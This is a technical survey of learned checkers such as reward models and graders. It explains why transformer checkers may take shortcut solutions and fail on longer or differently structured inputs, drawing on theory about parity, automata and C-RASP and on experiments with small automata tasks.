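# Shortcut solutions and length-generalization failures in learned checkers

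## What a learned checker is and what it means to fail on longer inputs

A learned checker is a trained neural network that accepts, rejects or scores its input. AI developers use learned checkers to mark solutions to mathematics problems, choose among candidate answers, review records of agents (language models that act through software tools over many steps), and supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Nearly all are transformers, the architecture behind current large language models.

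Transformers have a known weakness on step-by-step procedures such as adding long numbers or tracking a changing state. A transformer can learn to reproduce the procedure with a much shallower computation, whose result may be right at the lengths seen in training but wrong on inputs that are longer or built differently. Most of the evidence concerns networks that produce answers. It does not necessarily apply to networks that check answers, because checking an answer is sometimes a much easier computation than producing it.

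### Kinds of checker, and why anyone uses them

The simplest learned checker is a string classifier, which decides whether a string of symbols belongs to a language. A language here is a set of strings defined by a rule. The Dyck language, for example, is the set of correctly nested strings of brackets. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) set aside one output symbol as "accept" and count a transformer as recognizing a language only if it outputs that symbol for exactly the strings in the language, at every length, which no finite test can confirm.

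Graders are learned checkers, built on large language models, that judge the outputs of AI systems. An outcome reward model gives one score to a whole solution, and a process reward model gives one to each step. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) represents a solution to a problem p as a sequence τ of steps τ₁, …, τₙ. The outcome model computes r = R(p, τ), and the process model computes rᵢ from the problem, the earlier steps and step i. Developers commonly train the outcome model as a yes/no classifier of whether the final answer is correct.

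Labels for single steps are harder to get. Either people mark each step, or a program samples many continuations from that step and records what fraction reach the known answer. This fraction doesn't directly measure whether the step is correct, so a correct step can score low and an incorrect one can score high.

Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, use an example to show why the choice of grader matters. A model asked to solve 2x + 4 = 10 writes that x must be half of 10, which is 5, then that 5 − 2 = 3, and so x = 3. The answer is correct, but the reasoning is invalid. An outcome reward model may well give this solution a high score, while a process reward model at least scores the bad step separately.

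An LLM judge is a language model prompted to give a verdict without special training. It usually writes a critique, and the probability it assigns to the word "Correct" can be used when a numerical score is needed. A probe is a small classifier, often a single linear layer, that reads a language model's internal activations (the numbers passed from layer to layer) rather than its text.

When a program can check the work exactly, using a proof assistant, a test suite or a stored answer, there is little reason to rely on a neural network's judgment instead. But Xiao and Zhu point out that formal checkers do not suit an essay or a travel plan, and that someone must first translate the reasoning into code. Rule-based checks usually need a reference answer, as the survey by Liu and colleagues notes, and many return only a single pass or fail at the end. A correct answer may also come in a form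 the rule does not cover, which *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) gives as a reason for learned reward models.

A learned checker can itself be wrong. It makes a false acceptance when it passes wrong work and a false rejection when it fails correct work. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) treats the two errors very differently. Its stricter goal is a verifier that never accepts a faulty chain of reasoning and accepts the correct ones on most problems. A single accuracy figure doesn't separate the two errors. For example, a checker that rejects every long input makes no false acceptances on those inputs, but it falsely rejects all the correct ones.

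### A fixed number of layers

A transformer processes its input in layers. Within a layer, all positions gather information from other positions in the layer below at the same time. The number of layers, L, is the same whether the input has ten symbols or ten thousand. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ceiling of a Task* that information therefore travels at most L steps in one forward pass, so a longer input makes the computation wider but not deeper. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has 80 layers (Merrill and Sabharwal), so a single pass through it cannot carry out ten thousand steps one after another. A recurrent network can, because it reads its input one symbol at a time and updates a running memory, so its depth grows with the input.

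A language model can get around this limit by writing tokens and reading them back as input. Each token gives it another pass, so T tokens give T passes in sequence. A scratchpad, or chain of thought, uses these passes to write out intermediate steps before the answer. Graders differ in whether they write out reasoning before a verdict. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains one process reward model that outputs only a verdict per step and another that writes a rationale before each verdict, which gives the second far more sequential computation. Looped transformers, which Merrill and Sabharwal study, get around the limit by repeating a block of layers more times on longer inputs.

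The limit applies only to doing T steps in order, so one pass may reach the same result if a shallower route exists. Even where no such route works at every length, a network of fixed depth may still be right on all inputs up to some length.

### Parity as the running example

A semiautomaton is a finite set of states together with a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the next input symbol: qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ). Long addition can be described this way, with the carry as the state. So can computing parity, which means determining whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones. The two states are even and odd, and a 1 switches the state while a 0 leaves it unchanged. Starting from even, the string 1011 takes the state through odd, odd, even, odd.

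A parity checker accepts a string if the final state is even, so it should reject 1011. Flipping any bit reverses the correct verdict. A checker that ignores part of its input can therefore do no better than chance on random strings.

Now suppose the input also gives, beside each bit, the running parity that some other system claims for it. The network then only has to check that each claimed value follows from the previous claimed value and the current bit. It can run all these checks in parallel, and the work passes if every check does. He and colleagues conclude more generally that a process reward model that scores a chain of reasoning in one pass can check the chain only if each step follows by a shallow computation from the input and a bounded number of earlier steps. If the chain skips steps that can only be computed sequentially, the model would have to compute them itself, which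 it cannot do in one pass. If only the conclusion is written, the model would have to solve the whole problem in one pass. So a long solution with every step written out can be easier to check than a short one that skips steps, and the number of steps alone is a poor measure of what a checker has to compute.

### Leaving the training distribution

A network's training distribution is the kinds of input used to train it and how often each kind appears. Suppose a parity checker is trained on strings of up to 40 bits, with each bit set by a fair coin toss. Testing it on 80-bit strings measures length generalization, the ability to stay correct on inputs longer than any seen in training. Testing it on 40-bit strings in which nine bits out of ten are ones measures how it handles a structural shift, a change in how inputs are built at the same length. For a grader, a structural shift might be a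 solution that makes an error halfway through and then corrects it, when no solution in training corrected an error.

In practice the two tend to occur together. An 80-bit string has about twice as many ones as a 40-bit string, and longer mathematical solutions tend to belong to harder problems. In their survey of reward models, Liu, Xu and colleagues find that many graders, especially those that output only a score, get worse when the problems change in difficulty or domain, or when the reasoning is in a different format. A grader that does badly on long solutions may therefore be failing because of their length, difficulty, domain or format.

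### Two meanings of "shortcut"

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) uses "shortcut" in a purely computational sense. For a given semiautomaton, a shortcut is a sequence of networks, one for each input length T, that output the right states for every input of that length and whose depth grows more slowly than T. A shortcut in this sense can therefore be exactly right. The interesting ones are also reasonably narrow, since a very wide network of constant depth could store the answer to every input. For bit strings of length 100, it would have to store about 10³⁰ answers.

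A statistical shortcut is a rule that agrees with the intended one on the training distribution and departs from it elsewhere. Suppose a parity checker should accept strings with an even number of ones, but every string in its training set contains at most one 1. The rule "accept only strings of zeros" then fits the training set perfectly. The shortest string it gets wrong is 11, which it rejects despite the even number of ones. It rejects nearly all long random strings and is right about half the time, because about half of them have an odd number of ones. Anyone plotting its accuracy against length would probably report a failure of length generalization, even though the rule is wrong on a string of two bits and correct on a string of a million zeros.

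Liu and colleagues observe that a computational shortcut can also be a statistical one when a network has only partly learned it. Their definition of a computational shortcut allows a different network for each input length, so exactness at length 100 doesn't imply that the same weights will be exact at length 200. Showing that a checker is shallow therefore doesn't show that it is unreliable. A perfect score on held-out inputs like those used in training doesn't show whether the checker performs the exact computation or only gives the same answers on such inputs.

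### How much decline to expect anyway

A checker that has learned the intended rule but applies it with a little noise will still do worse on longer inputs. If it errs independently on each step with probability e, it gets all n steps right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 0.01, that probability is about 0.90 at 10 steps and 0.37 at 100. It drops below one half at 69 steps, a figure that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives for agents. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of steps after which success falls to a level s as roughly ln s / ln(1 − e). If the error rate is halved to 0.005, success falls to one half after about 138 steps instead of 69.

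The baseline's prediction for a verdict depends on how the checker computes that verdict. Suppose a process reward model misjudges good and bad steps equally often, and its overall score is the lowest of its step scores, which is one of two rules that Xiao and Zhu describe.

- A correct solution passes only if the model judges every step rightly, so at e = 0.01 false rejections rise from about 10% at 10 steps to 63% at 100.
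- A solution with one bad step passes only if the model misses that step and raises no false alarm on the rest. The probability is e(1 − e)ⁿ⁻¹, which falls from 0.9% to 0.4%.

Under this rule, independent errors make a grader more likely to reject long solutions, so an increase in false acceptances with length would need another explanation. Under the other rule, which averages the step scores, the averaging alone can explain the increase. If one step scores 0 and the rest score 1, the average is 0.90 for a 10-step solution and 0.99 for a 100-step one, so a grader with a pass mark of 0.95 rejects the first and accepts the second.

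If a parity checker tracks the state bit by bit and switches to the wrong state with probability e at each bit, two errors cancel, so its final verdict on an n-bit input is right with probability (1 + (1 − 2e)ⁿ)/2. For e = 0.01, this is 0.91 at 10 bits and 0.57 at 100. As inputs get longer, accuracy falls towards one half, the level of guessing, rather than zero.

Real errors are seldom independent. The measurements so far come mostly from models that perform tasks rather than check them, and they deviate from independence in both directions. Sinha and colleagues had language models keep a running sum of numbers looked up in a dictionary supplied in the prompt, one number per turn. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. A constant error rate of about 4.5% per turn would produce that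 decline, but the rate rose over the turns. When they planted more errors in the earlier turns, later accuracy dropped further, though not in models that reasoned at length before answering. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports an error rate of 3.1% on steps that follow a correct step and 8.9% on steps that follow an error.

*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) found the opposite deviation. GPT-5.5 passed single segments of a workflow 94.9% of the time. If errors were independent, it would complete about 35% of chains of 20 segments, but it completed 72.7%. Part of that gap comes from lenient grading of the earlier segments. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls independent error a useful null model rather than a confirmed law, which seems about right.

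So a decline in accuracy with length is not by itself evidence of a shortcut. A rise in the error rate per step is stronger evidence. If success requires every step to be right, an accuracy of A at n steps implies an error rate per step of 1 − A^(1/n). A checker that scores 0.90 at 10 steps and 0.37 at 100 has an error rate of about 0.01 at both lengths, so its decline needs no further explanation. If it scored 0.05 at 100 steps instead, its error rate would have risen from about 0.01 to about 0.03.

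Even then, a shortcut is only one possible explanation. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives two other reasons why the success rate on a long task can fall below the product of the success rates on its steps: the individual steps may be harder, or the accumulated history may interfere with later steps. Its remedy for agents is to match the difficulty of the steps and to compare runs that keep their history with runs that start from a clean or repaired state. A similar test for a checker would be to place the same faulty step in a short solution and a long one, with everything the step depends on still in view, and see whether the verdict changes.

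## Theory of which learned rules hold at greater lengths

A training set whose longest string has N bits does not determine the correct label for any longer string. If a rule labels every string of up to N bits correctly, reversing its labels on some longer strings produces another rule that fits the training data equally well. For example, there are 2⁴¹ strings of 41 bits, and any labelling of them is compatible with a perfect score on strings of up to 40 bits. How a trained checker labels strings of N + 1 bits therefore depends on which of the fitting rules the learning process selects.

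For example, suppose parity checker A accepts every bit string with an even number of ones, while checker B accepts only those with an even number of ones up to 40. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses B's truncated form of parity as a test case. The two checkers agree on all strings of up to 41 bits and first disagree on the string of 42 ones, which A accepts and B rejects. B wrongly rejects about 21% of random 80-bit strings and about half of random 200-bit strings.

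A third checker, which accepts a string if the number of ones is even or greater than 40, also fits every string of up to 40 bits. All its errors on longer strings are false acceptances. So a perfect training score doesn't indicate which kind of error to expect on longer strings.

### Learners that pick the simplest rule

A proof that a learner will be right on longer inputs has to assume something about which rule it picks, usually that it picks the simplest one that fits the training data. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) starts from a theorem that Gold proved in 1967. The learner receives the correct label of every string up to length N, tries candidate rules from simplest to most complex, and returns the first one that fits. Only finitely many candidates come before the intended rule, and each wrong one mislabels at least one string. Once N is large enough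 for the training set to include a counterexample to each of them, the learner returns the intended rule, which is right at every length.

Gold's theorem doesn't give a value for N. Chen and colleagues ask how large N must be, given the complexity of the intended rule. Suppose the rules are finite automata (semiautomata with a starting state and some states marked as accepting) and complexity is the number of states. Training on all strings up to length 2c − 2 is enough to identify an automaton with c states. Parity has two states, so the seven strings of length two or less are enough. Checker B needs 42 states because it has to count, so this learner would choose A.

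A sufficient N exists for each context-free grammar, a type of rule system that can define the Dyck language, but no program can compute an upper bound on N from the grammar's size. With such a bound, a program could decide whether any two grammars generate the same language by comparing them on all strings up to that length, and no program can decide that in general.

### What counts as simple for a transformer

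The number of states in a rule evidently doesn't determine how easily transformers learn it, since parity would then be among the easiest rules. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines a measure of simplicity that suits transformers better. Its idealized learner considers transformers that can read inputs of up to n symbols. It picks one that is exactly right on all inputs up to length n/2 and has nearly the lowest possible complexity score. The score rises with the number of layers, the number of attention heads (the parts of a layer that gather information from other positions), the numerical precision and the size of the weights. It also includes a penalty to discourage accidental attention between distant positions that never occurred together in training. Position may affect the computation only through the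 distance between symbols.

The theorem concerns rules that one idealized transformer of fixed size and precision can compute at all lengths, using position only in a periodic or local way. For such a rule, once n exceeds some length N₀, every transformer the learner picks after fitting inputs of up to n/2 symbols is correct on inputs of up to n symbols. Conversely, if the learner succeeds in this way with a bounded complexity score, such an idealized transformer exists. The theorem does not give a value for N₀. Standard training doesn't include the learner's penalty on distant attention, although Huang, Yang and colleagues argue that the usual random initialization has a similar effect.

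Researchers test whether a rule qualifies by trying to write it in C-RASP, a small programming language. Its programs count the earlier positions that meet some condition and compare weighted sums of those counts. Majority, the rule that accepts strings with more ones than zeros, needs a single comparison. Parity has no C-RASP program, because no fixed set of such comparisons can distinguish an even number of ones from an odd number at every length.

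Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, identify two more obstacles: copying arbitrary strings, and finding the latest value of something that has changed several times. A grader has to find the latest value whenever a step in an agent's record depends on a value that earlier steps have changed.

When the record has a claimed running parity beside each bit, a checker can count the claims that don't follow from the previous claim and the current bit, and accept the record only if that count is zero and the final claim is "even". This requires looking at the neighbouring position and comparing counts, both of which the theorem allows. So the theorem predicts success at greater lengths for a transformer that checks this record, but not for one that has to compute parity from the bits alone.

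According to Kraus and colleagues, transformers tend to handle longer inputs on tasks that have a C-RASP program and tend to fail on tasks that don't. But the lack of a C-RASP program doesn't guarantee failure. In *The Counting Power of Transformers*, Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) prove that C-RASP can't express rules such as "the square of the number of a's is at least the number of b's", yet they trained transformers on such rules efficiently.

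### How long the training strings must be

Even when a rule has a C-RASP program, the training length that guarantees success may be impractically long. Chen and colleagues prove bounds on this length for restricted one- and two-layer programs. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (cited by Zetzsche and colleagues) later show that no computable bound exists for the full language, but they give an exponential bound for C-RASP₊, the part of the language that corresponds to transformers with fixed numerical precision.

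| Intended rule | Measure of complexity | Training length that suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Finite automaton | c states | 2c − 2 |
| Context-free grammar | length of its description | no computable bound |
| One-layer C-RASP program | precision T | order of T² |
| Two-layer C-RASP program, restricted | precision T, K heads | T to a power of order K |
| C-RASP₊ program | size of the program | exponential in the size |
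| Any C-RASP program | size of the program | no computable bound |

Zetzsche and colleagues prove that a singly exponential number of training strings is enough, even though the training length is exponential and the number of strings up to that length is doubly exponential. They write strings in compressed form, so that a thousand repetitions of a symbol take only a few characters. Any two different C-RASP₊ programs disagree on some string whose compressed form has length polynomial in the size of the programs. The learner therefore needs only the strings with short compressed forms, though some of them are very long when written out. The same holds for one-layer C-RASP programs.

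The result helps explain a puzzle about checker B. For any fixed cap on the number of ones, truncated parity has a C-RASP program, so transformers should learn it at all lengths according to the theory, but in experiments they fail even with a cap of 50. Zetzsche and colleagues point out that the program's size is polynomial in the cap k, so their bound on the number of training strings is exponential in k. For the rule "more than k ones", the bound is only polynomial in k, and their transformers did much better on it. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because an upper bound does not prove that a learner needs that many strings.

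### Rules that depend on every bit

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, give another explanation of why parity is hard, without relying on an idealized learner. A rule's sensitivity at a given string is the number of bits that would change the output if flipped individually. Its average over all n-bit strings is n for parity, roughly proportional to √n for majority, and 1 for a rule that reads only the first bit.

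Attention averages over positions, so with moderate weights one bit among n usually shifts the result by only about 1/n. A network must amplify this small shift to reverse its output, which it can do through layer normalization, a step that rescales activations to a standard spread. Hahn and Rofin prove that if the weights stay fixed, the average squared amplification that parity requires grows roughly as √n, ignoring logarithmic factors. This amplification makes the network very sensitive to small changes in its weights.

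Their second theorem makes this precise for networks whose width is more than 12 times their depth. If a network computes parity with outputs of +1 and −1, shifting its weights in a random direction changes its outputs on long enough inputs by at least about 1 in mean square, however small the shift. Replacing every output with an uninformative 0 would also change them by 1. The corresponding bound for majority falls to zero. Working parity networks therefore occupy very narrow regions of weight space. Training is unlikely to find these regions, and their narrowness matters more as inputs get longer. In Hahn and Rofin's experiments, the training loss around parity networks became steeper as inputs grew, while its steepness around majority networks barely changed.

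This claim is about which solutions training produces, since transformers that compute parity at every length exist. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites later work by Vasudeva and colleagues on functions with more than two output values, where lower sensitivity also correlated with greater robustness and flatter minima.

The implications of average sensitivity are less clear for a checker of written steps. A rule that accepts a solution only if all n steps are right has sensitivity n at a fully correct solution, since making any one step wrong changes the verdict. But its average sensitivity over all patterns of right and wrong steps is 2n/2ⁿ, or about 0.00004 for 20 steps. The theorems about averages therefore give no reason to expect such a checker to fail, but they also don't show that it will succeed on solutions that are correct or nearly correct,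 where the sensitivity is concentrated.

### Rules learned as a chain of thought

A model that writes out intermediate steps still has to learn a procedure that works for longer chains than it saw in training. Kraus and colleagues apply the idealized learner of Huang, Yang and colleagues to chains of thought written in a fixed set of symbols. They prove that if a yes/no problem has a chain of thought that C-RASP can express, even with the local use of position, the problem lies in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve using gates that count their inputs. Transformers without chain of thought are already limited to TC⁰.

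For a problem outside the class, there is some schedule of longer test lengths on which the learner fails for infinitely many training lengths. Tracking the order of five objects through a series of rearrangements is probably such a problem. For problems with a suitable chain, the theorem guarantees success beyond some finite training length but does not specify that length. The limitation no longer applies if the set of symbols can grow with the problem, and Kraus and colleagues base a remedy on this.

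Parity is in TC⁰ and has a suitable chain of thought. The model writes alternating markers for "even" and "odd" until there is one more marker than there are ones in the input, and the last marker is the answer. When Kraus and colleagues instead trained transformers from scratch on ordinary chains of thought for parity, which follow a different procedure, the models failed on longer inputs.

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, replace the idealized learner with gradient descent, the method that developers actually use. In exchange they assume a very small model, a single layer without position information, and artificial state-tracking tasks up to some maximum length d. The model trains on short problems of constant length. How far it then extrapolates depends on the algebra of the task:

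- In some tasks exactly one action leads from any given state to any other. Parity is an example, because only a 1 leads from even to odd. Here the model is right up to length dᶜ for some constant c between 0 and 1, far beyond its training length.
- In other tasks many actions lead from one state to another. If the state is the position of one object among five, many rearrangements move it from first place to third. Here the model is right only up to a constant multiple of its training length.

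The difference comes from attention. At each step the model has to retrieve the current state and the next action. In the first group of tasks, attention concentrates sharply on those two items. In the second group, distracting items draw some of it away, which does more harm as the chain gets longer. Each further round of training on the model's own longer solutions can double the range, up to d.

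This doesn't contradict the barrier that Kraus and colleagues found, because the proof holds only up to a maximum length. Both results matter for graders that write a rationale before their verdict, since a grader trained on short rationales may not have learned a procedure that works for long ones.

### Guarantees for learned verifiers

Work on learning to check begins with a set H of candidate verifiers and asks how many examples a learner needs to find a good one. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* assumes that H contains a perfect verifier. For what it calls simple verification, the learner receives problems with solutions drawn from some distribution D, each labelled as correct or with the position of its first faulty step. Any candidate that fits

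(1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

such examples has, with probability at least 1 − δ, an error rate of at most ε on new examples from D. With a million candidates and ε = δ = 0.01, that comes to about 1,840 examples. For infinite classes, the size of H gives way to its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The number of examples then grows only with the logarithm of the maximum solution length.

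The theorem applies only to solutions drawn from D. Suppose D contains no solution of more than 40 steps, and H contains two verifiers that agree up to 40 steps but disagree on longer solutions, as checkers A and B eventually do on strings. Both could have zero error on D. The learner may return either one, and the theorem holds regardless of how that verifier judges solutions of 41 steps.

A weaker guarantee still holds under a milder shift. If no solution becomes more than w times as likely as it was under D, the error rate after the shift is at most wε, where ε is the error rate under D. A 1% error rate could therefore become 20% when w is 20. For solutions that never occur under D, no finite w exists, and the error rate could be 100%.

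Using a verifier can itself cause such a shift. If the verifier rejects a model's fifth step, the model revises the step and tries again, and the revised solution no longer comes from D. The paper therefore sets a stricter goal, called trustable verification. On most problems, the verifier must reject every faulty solution, including kinds that never appeared in training.

The number of training problems needed depends on how many correct solutions each problem has. If there are only a few and the learner is given all of them, the number is again (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)). The learner makes its own negative examples by taking each correct solution and replacing one step at a time with every other possible step. The resulting verifier rejects any valid reasoning outside the supplied solutions. If it must also reject at the first wrong step, a program can use it to do much of the work of solving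 a problem. When each problem has one accepted solution and there are few possible steps, the program can find that solution by trying every possible step at each point and keeping the one the verifier accepts.

If a problem has many correct solutions and the learner sees only one of them, chosen at random, the number of examples needed is proportional to |H| rather than to its logarithm. The learner keeps every candidate that accepts all the training examples, and accepts a new solution only if all the remaining candidates accept it. With the same million candidates, the bound is about 690 million examples for a verifier that accepts at least 90% of correct solutions on 99% of problems.

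Other methods have this weakness too. The paper constructs a class in which each candidate rejects a different small group of solutions and accepts everything else. Each correct example rules out at most one candidate, so with a million candidates, 250,000 examples are too few for any learner that must accept even half of the correct solutions.

If the perfect verifier is among the candidates, the unanimity rule never accepts faulty work of any length. But it may reject correct long solutions, because it rejects any solution that even one fitting candidate rejects. If H contains both A and B, for example, the rule rejects the string of 42 ones, which A correctly accepts. If H contains, for every longer input, a fitting candidate that rejects it, the rule rejects all longer inputs and is useless at those lengths. The guarantee that the rule accepts most correct solutions covers only problems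 from the training distribution, and longer solutions often belong to different problems.

The learner can need fewer examples if H has more structure. Suppose each candidate corresponds to a set of permitted axioms and accepts any solution that uses only those axioms. With n possible axioms there are 2ⁿ candidates, but a number of examples proportional to n is enough. The learner permits the axioms it has seen in correct solutions. Since the resulting rule checks every step against the same list, it works for solutions of any length. This guarantee assumes that a solution is correct exactly when it uses only axioms from some fixed set.

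### Trading false acceptances for false rejections

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption of a fixed distribution. Solutions arrive one at a time in any order, possibly from a model that is reacting to the verifier, and after each verdict an expert reveals the first faulty step. A learner choosing from a class H of verifiers can keep its total mistakes to order log |H| if it may make both false acceptances and false rejections. If it must never accept a faulty step, then for some classes it can't guarantee fewer than |H| − 1 mistakes, all of them false rejections.

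Allowing even a few false acceptances greatly lowers the bound on total mistakes. For a million candidates, the general bound is 999,999 mistakes with no false acceptances allowed, 1,413 with one, 181 with two and 19 with eighteen. For the class that produces the worst case, allowing one false acceptance reduces the total to one mistake.

These bounds hold for unfamiliar solutions because the expert keeps correcting the verifier, so they don't carry over to a grader that developers train only once. Offline data can replace the expert if each problem has only a few correct solutions and the learner gets all of them. Recordings of an expert verifier working with the model are not enough in general. With the same number of examples, a verifier trained on such recordings can have a false acceptance rate higher by a factor proportional to the VC dimension of H. In the construction that proves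 this, the verifier first rejects a correct step. The model then responds with solutions that are rare in the recordings, and these include a faulty step that the verifier has not learned to reject.

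## Experiments on automata and arithmetic

Most theorems about longer inputs concern idealized learners, so researchers use experiments to study what ordinary training produces. They train transformers on small tasks with exactly known rules, such as tracking the state of an automaton or adding two numbers, for which a short program can supply the right answer at any length. These networks compute answers and do not judge anyone's work, so their failures are most relevant to checkers that see only a problem and a final answer.

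### Nineteen automata at length 100

Liu and colleagues trained transformers to simulate 19 semiautomata. Each network read 100 random symbols and had to output the semiautomaton's state after each one. The tasks included computing parity and sums modulo 3 to 8, tracking a walker on a line with a wall at each end, processing brackets nested at most four deep, and tracking the order of four or five objects as they were repeatedly rearranged. The networks used the architecture of the language model GPT-2, with 1 to 16 layers.

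A network with far fewer layers than steps can do this by combining symbols before it works out any state. Two rearrangements in a row amount to one rearrangement, so one stage can merge neighbouring symbols into pairs, the next can merge pairs into fours, and seven stages cover 100 symbols. Liu and colleagues prove that this works for every semiautomaton, with a depth proportional to log T. Many automata need even fewer layers. Parity needs only one, in which attention adds up the ones and the rest of the layer looks up whether the total is even.

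Ordinary training produced shortcuts for all 19 tasks. In each case, some network exceeded 99% accuracy on new random sequences of the same length. Memorization can't explain this, because the networks saw only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. The number they saw was at most a million according to the paper's main text, or between 600,000 and 5 million according to its appendix. Harder automata needed more layers. A one-layer network reached 99.3% on brackets and a two-layer network reached 99.8% on parity, but tracking the order of five objects took 13 layers to reach 99.3%.

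These figures come from the best of 20 training runs because Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether training can find a shortcut at all. A developer who trains one network should expect a result closer to the median, which was often much lower.

| Task | Layers | Best of 20 runs | Median run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 2 | 99.8% | 83.0% |
| Parity | 8 | 99.7% | 84.9% |
| Parity | 16 | 100% | 99.3% |
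| Sum modulo 4 | 15 | 100% | 64.3% |
| Order of five objects | 10 | 94.8% | 59.0% |
| Order of five objects | 13 | 99.3% | 91.2% |

Training was also unstable. Some networks lost accuracy as training continued, and adding layers did not always help.

The accuracy measure is also lenient, because it averages over all 100 positions. A parity network that was right at the first 98 positions and guessed at the last two would score 99%, but using its final state to accept or reject whole strings would be no more accurate than chance.

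### Parity with an unusual number of ones

A network that counts the ones in a string and then looks up whether the count is even can only look up counts it has learned. If trained networks work this way, they should fail on unusual counts even when the string is no longer than those in training.

Liu and colleagues trained networks on 40-bit strings in which each bit was a fair coin toss, then tested them on strings of the same length while varying the probability of a one from 5% to 95%. Accuracy fell sharply as the probability moved away from one half. When they sorted test strings by the number of ones, accuracy was lower for totals that were rare in training. An LSTM (long short-term memory, a common kind of recurrent network) had perfect accuracy throughout.

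About 96% of fair 40-bit strings contain between 14 and 26 ones. When each bit has a 90% chance of being a one, a string contains 36 ones on average, but only about one fair string in 11 million contains 36 or more. A network's training data could easily include no such string.

This test identifies the mechanism better than a test on longer strings does, because only the number of ones changes while the length and positions stay the same. On an 80-bit string, half the positions are new, attention has to cover twice as many symbols, and the total is often new as well. About 46% of random 80-bit strings contain more than 40 ones, which no training string could. If the network fails on these longer strings, any of these changes could be responsible. The pattern of errors in the test by total also helps identify the mechanism. A network that updated the parity bit by bit might make more mistakes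 as the number of ones rose, if it handled ones less reliably than zeros, but we would not expect it to do badly at both very low and very high totals.

The networks did worse on strings with few ones than on strings with many. Liu and colleagues suggest that the networks had linked each total to the positions where it usually occurred in training. The networks output the parity after every bit, so training included many totals of five near the start of a string but hardly any at position 40. When the researchers randomly shifted the position numbers during training, accuracy at low totals improved significantly.

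All this evidence comes from the networks' answers. Liu and colleagues didn't locate the total in the parity networks' activations, so the explanation is well supported but not proven. They did look inside networks trained on the walker task. Some attention heads spread their attention evenly over all earlier moves, as adding them up requires. Others concentrated on the last time the walker stood at a wall, since moves before that point no longer matter. Both patterns match a shortcut that Liu and colleagues had constructed by hand.

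Limiting input length would not be enough to prevent errors in a parity checker with this fault. The checker could score almost perfectly on random 40-bit strings and still fail on a 40-bit string of mostly ones.

### Longer strings and unfamiliar positions

Attention by itself ignores order, so transformers normally add to each symbol a position encoding, a set of numbers that depends on the symbol's place in the string. A network trained on strings of at most 40 symbols has not been trained on the encoding for position 41. This could make it fail on longer strings, whatever rule it has learned.

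Liu and colleagues trained networks on strings of 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 8 to 128 symbols, for parity and for brackets. Accuracy dropped sharply beyond 40 symbols, while the LSTM stayed perfect. They then trained other networks with a random number of up to 400 added to all the positions in each batch, so that the networks would see the encodings for positions 41 to 128 during training. This greatly improved accuracy on both tasks but did not make it perfect. Removing the position encodings had a similar effect.

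Unfamiliar positions therefore cause only part of the failure. Shifting a 40-bit string to positions 300 to 339 trains the network on those positions, but the string still has at most 40 ones, and no two of its symbols are more than 39 places apart. Larger counts of ones, which the network hasn't seen, remain a problem for parity. Unseen counts can't explain the remaining errors on brackets in the same way, because the nesting never exceeds four levels at any length, and Liu and colleagues don't explain those errors separately. Transformers that wrote out each state and gave more attention to recent symbols stayed accurate on both tasks.

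### Whether one rule serves every length

A network that repeats one learned step should get better at strings of 20 symbols by practising on strings of 10. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, tested this by measuring how many training examples a network needs. Their main task was to add up to 30 numbers modulo m, which is parity when m is 2. For each setting they searched for the smallest training set from which at least one of 15 runs learned the task, and they carried out more than 200,000 runs in all. They compared three kinds of supervision:

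- The network sees only the final answer.
- The network outputs the running total at each number as it reads it.
- The network reads all the numbers and then writes out the running totals as a chain of thought.

Transformers needed relatively few examples to learn a single length, especially with a chain of thought. A two-layer transformer learned the parity of 30-bit strings from 23 examples, but needed about 1,100 when the lengths ranged from 2 to 30. The gap was larger for six-layer transformers that output running totals. They learned sums modulo 5 from 9,200 examples when every sum had 20 numbers, but needed 2 million when the sums had between 2 and 20. An LSTM learned the same mixture from 80 examples. It also needed fewer examples as the maximum length grew, from 153 at length 5 to 47 at length 30, presumably because each longer example trained the same step more times.

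To express this as one number, Ebrahimi and colleagues define a sharing factor

κ = (N₂ + N₃ + … + N_L) / N_joint,

where Nₙ is the number of examples needed to learn length n alone and N_joint is the number needed to learn all lengths from 2 to L together. If κ is well above 1, examples of one length help with the others. If it is about 1, the network gains nothing from the mixture, and if it is below 1, the lengths interfere with each other. For sums modulo 5, transformers had a κ of about 1 or less with every kind of supervision. With a chain of thought it was 0.28, so training one network on all the lengths took about 3.6 times as many examples as training a separate network for each. The results for the order of five objects followed the same pattern.

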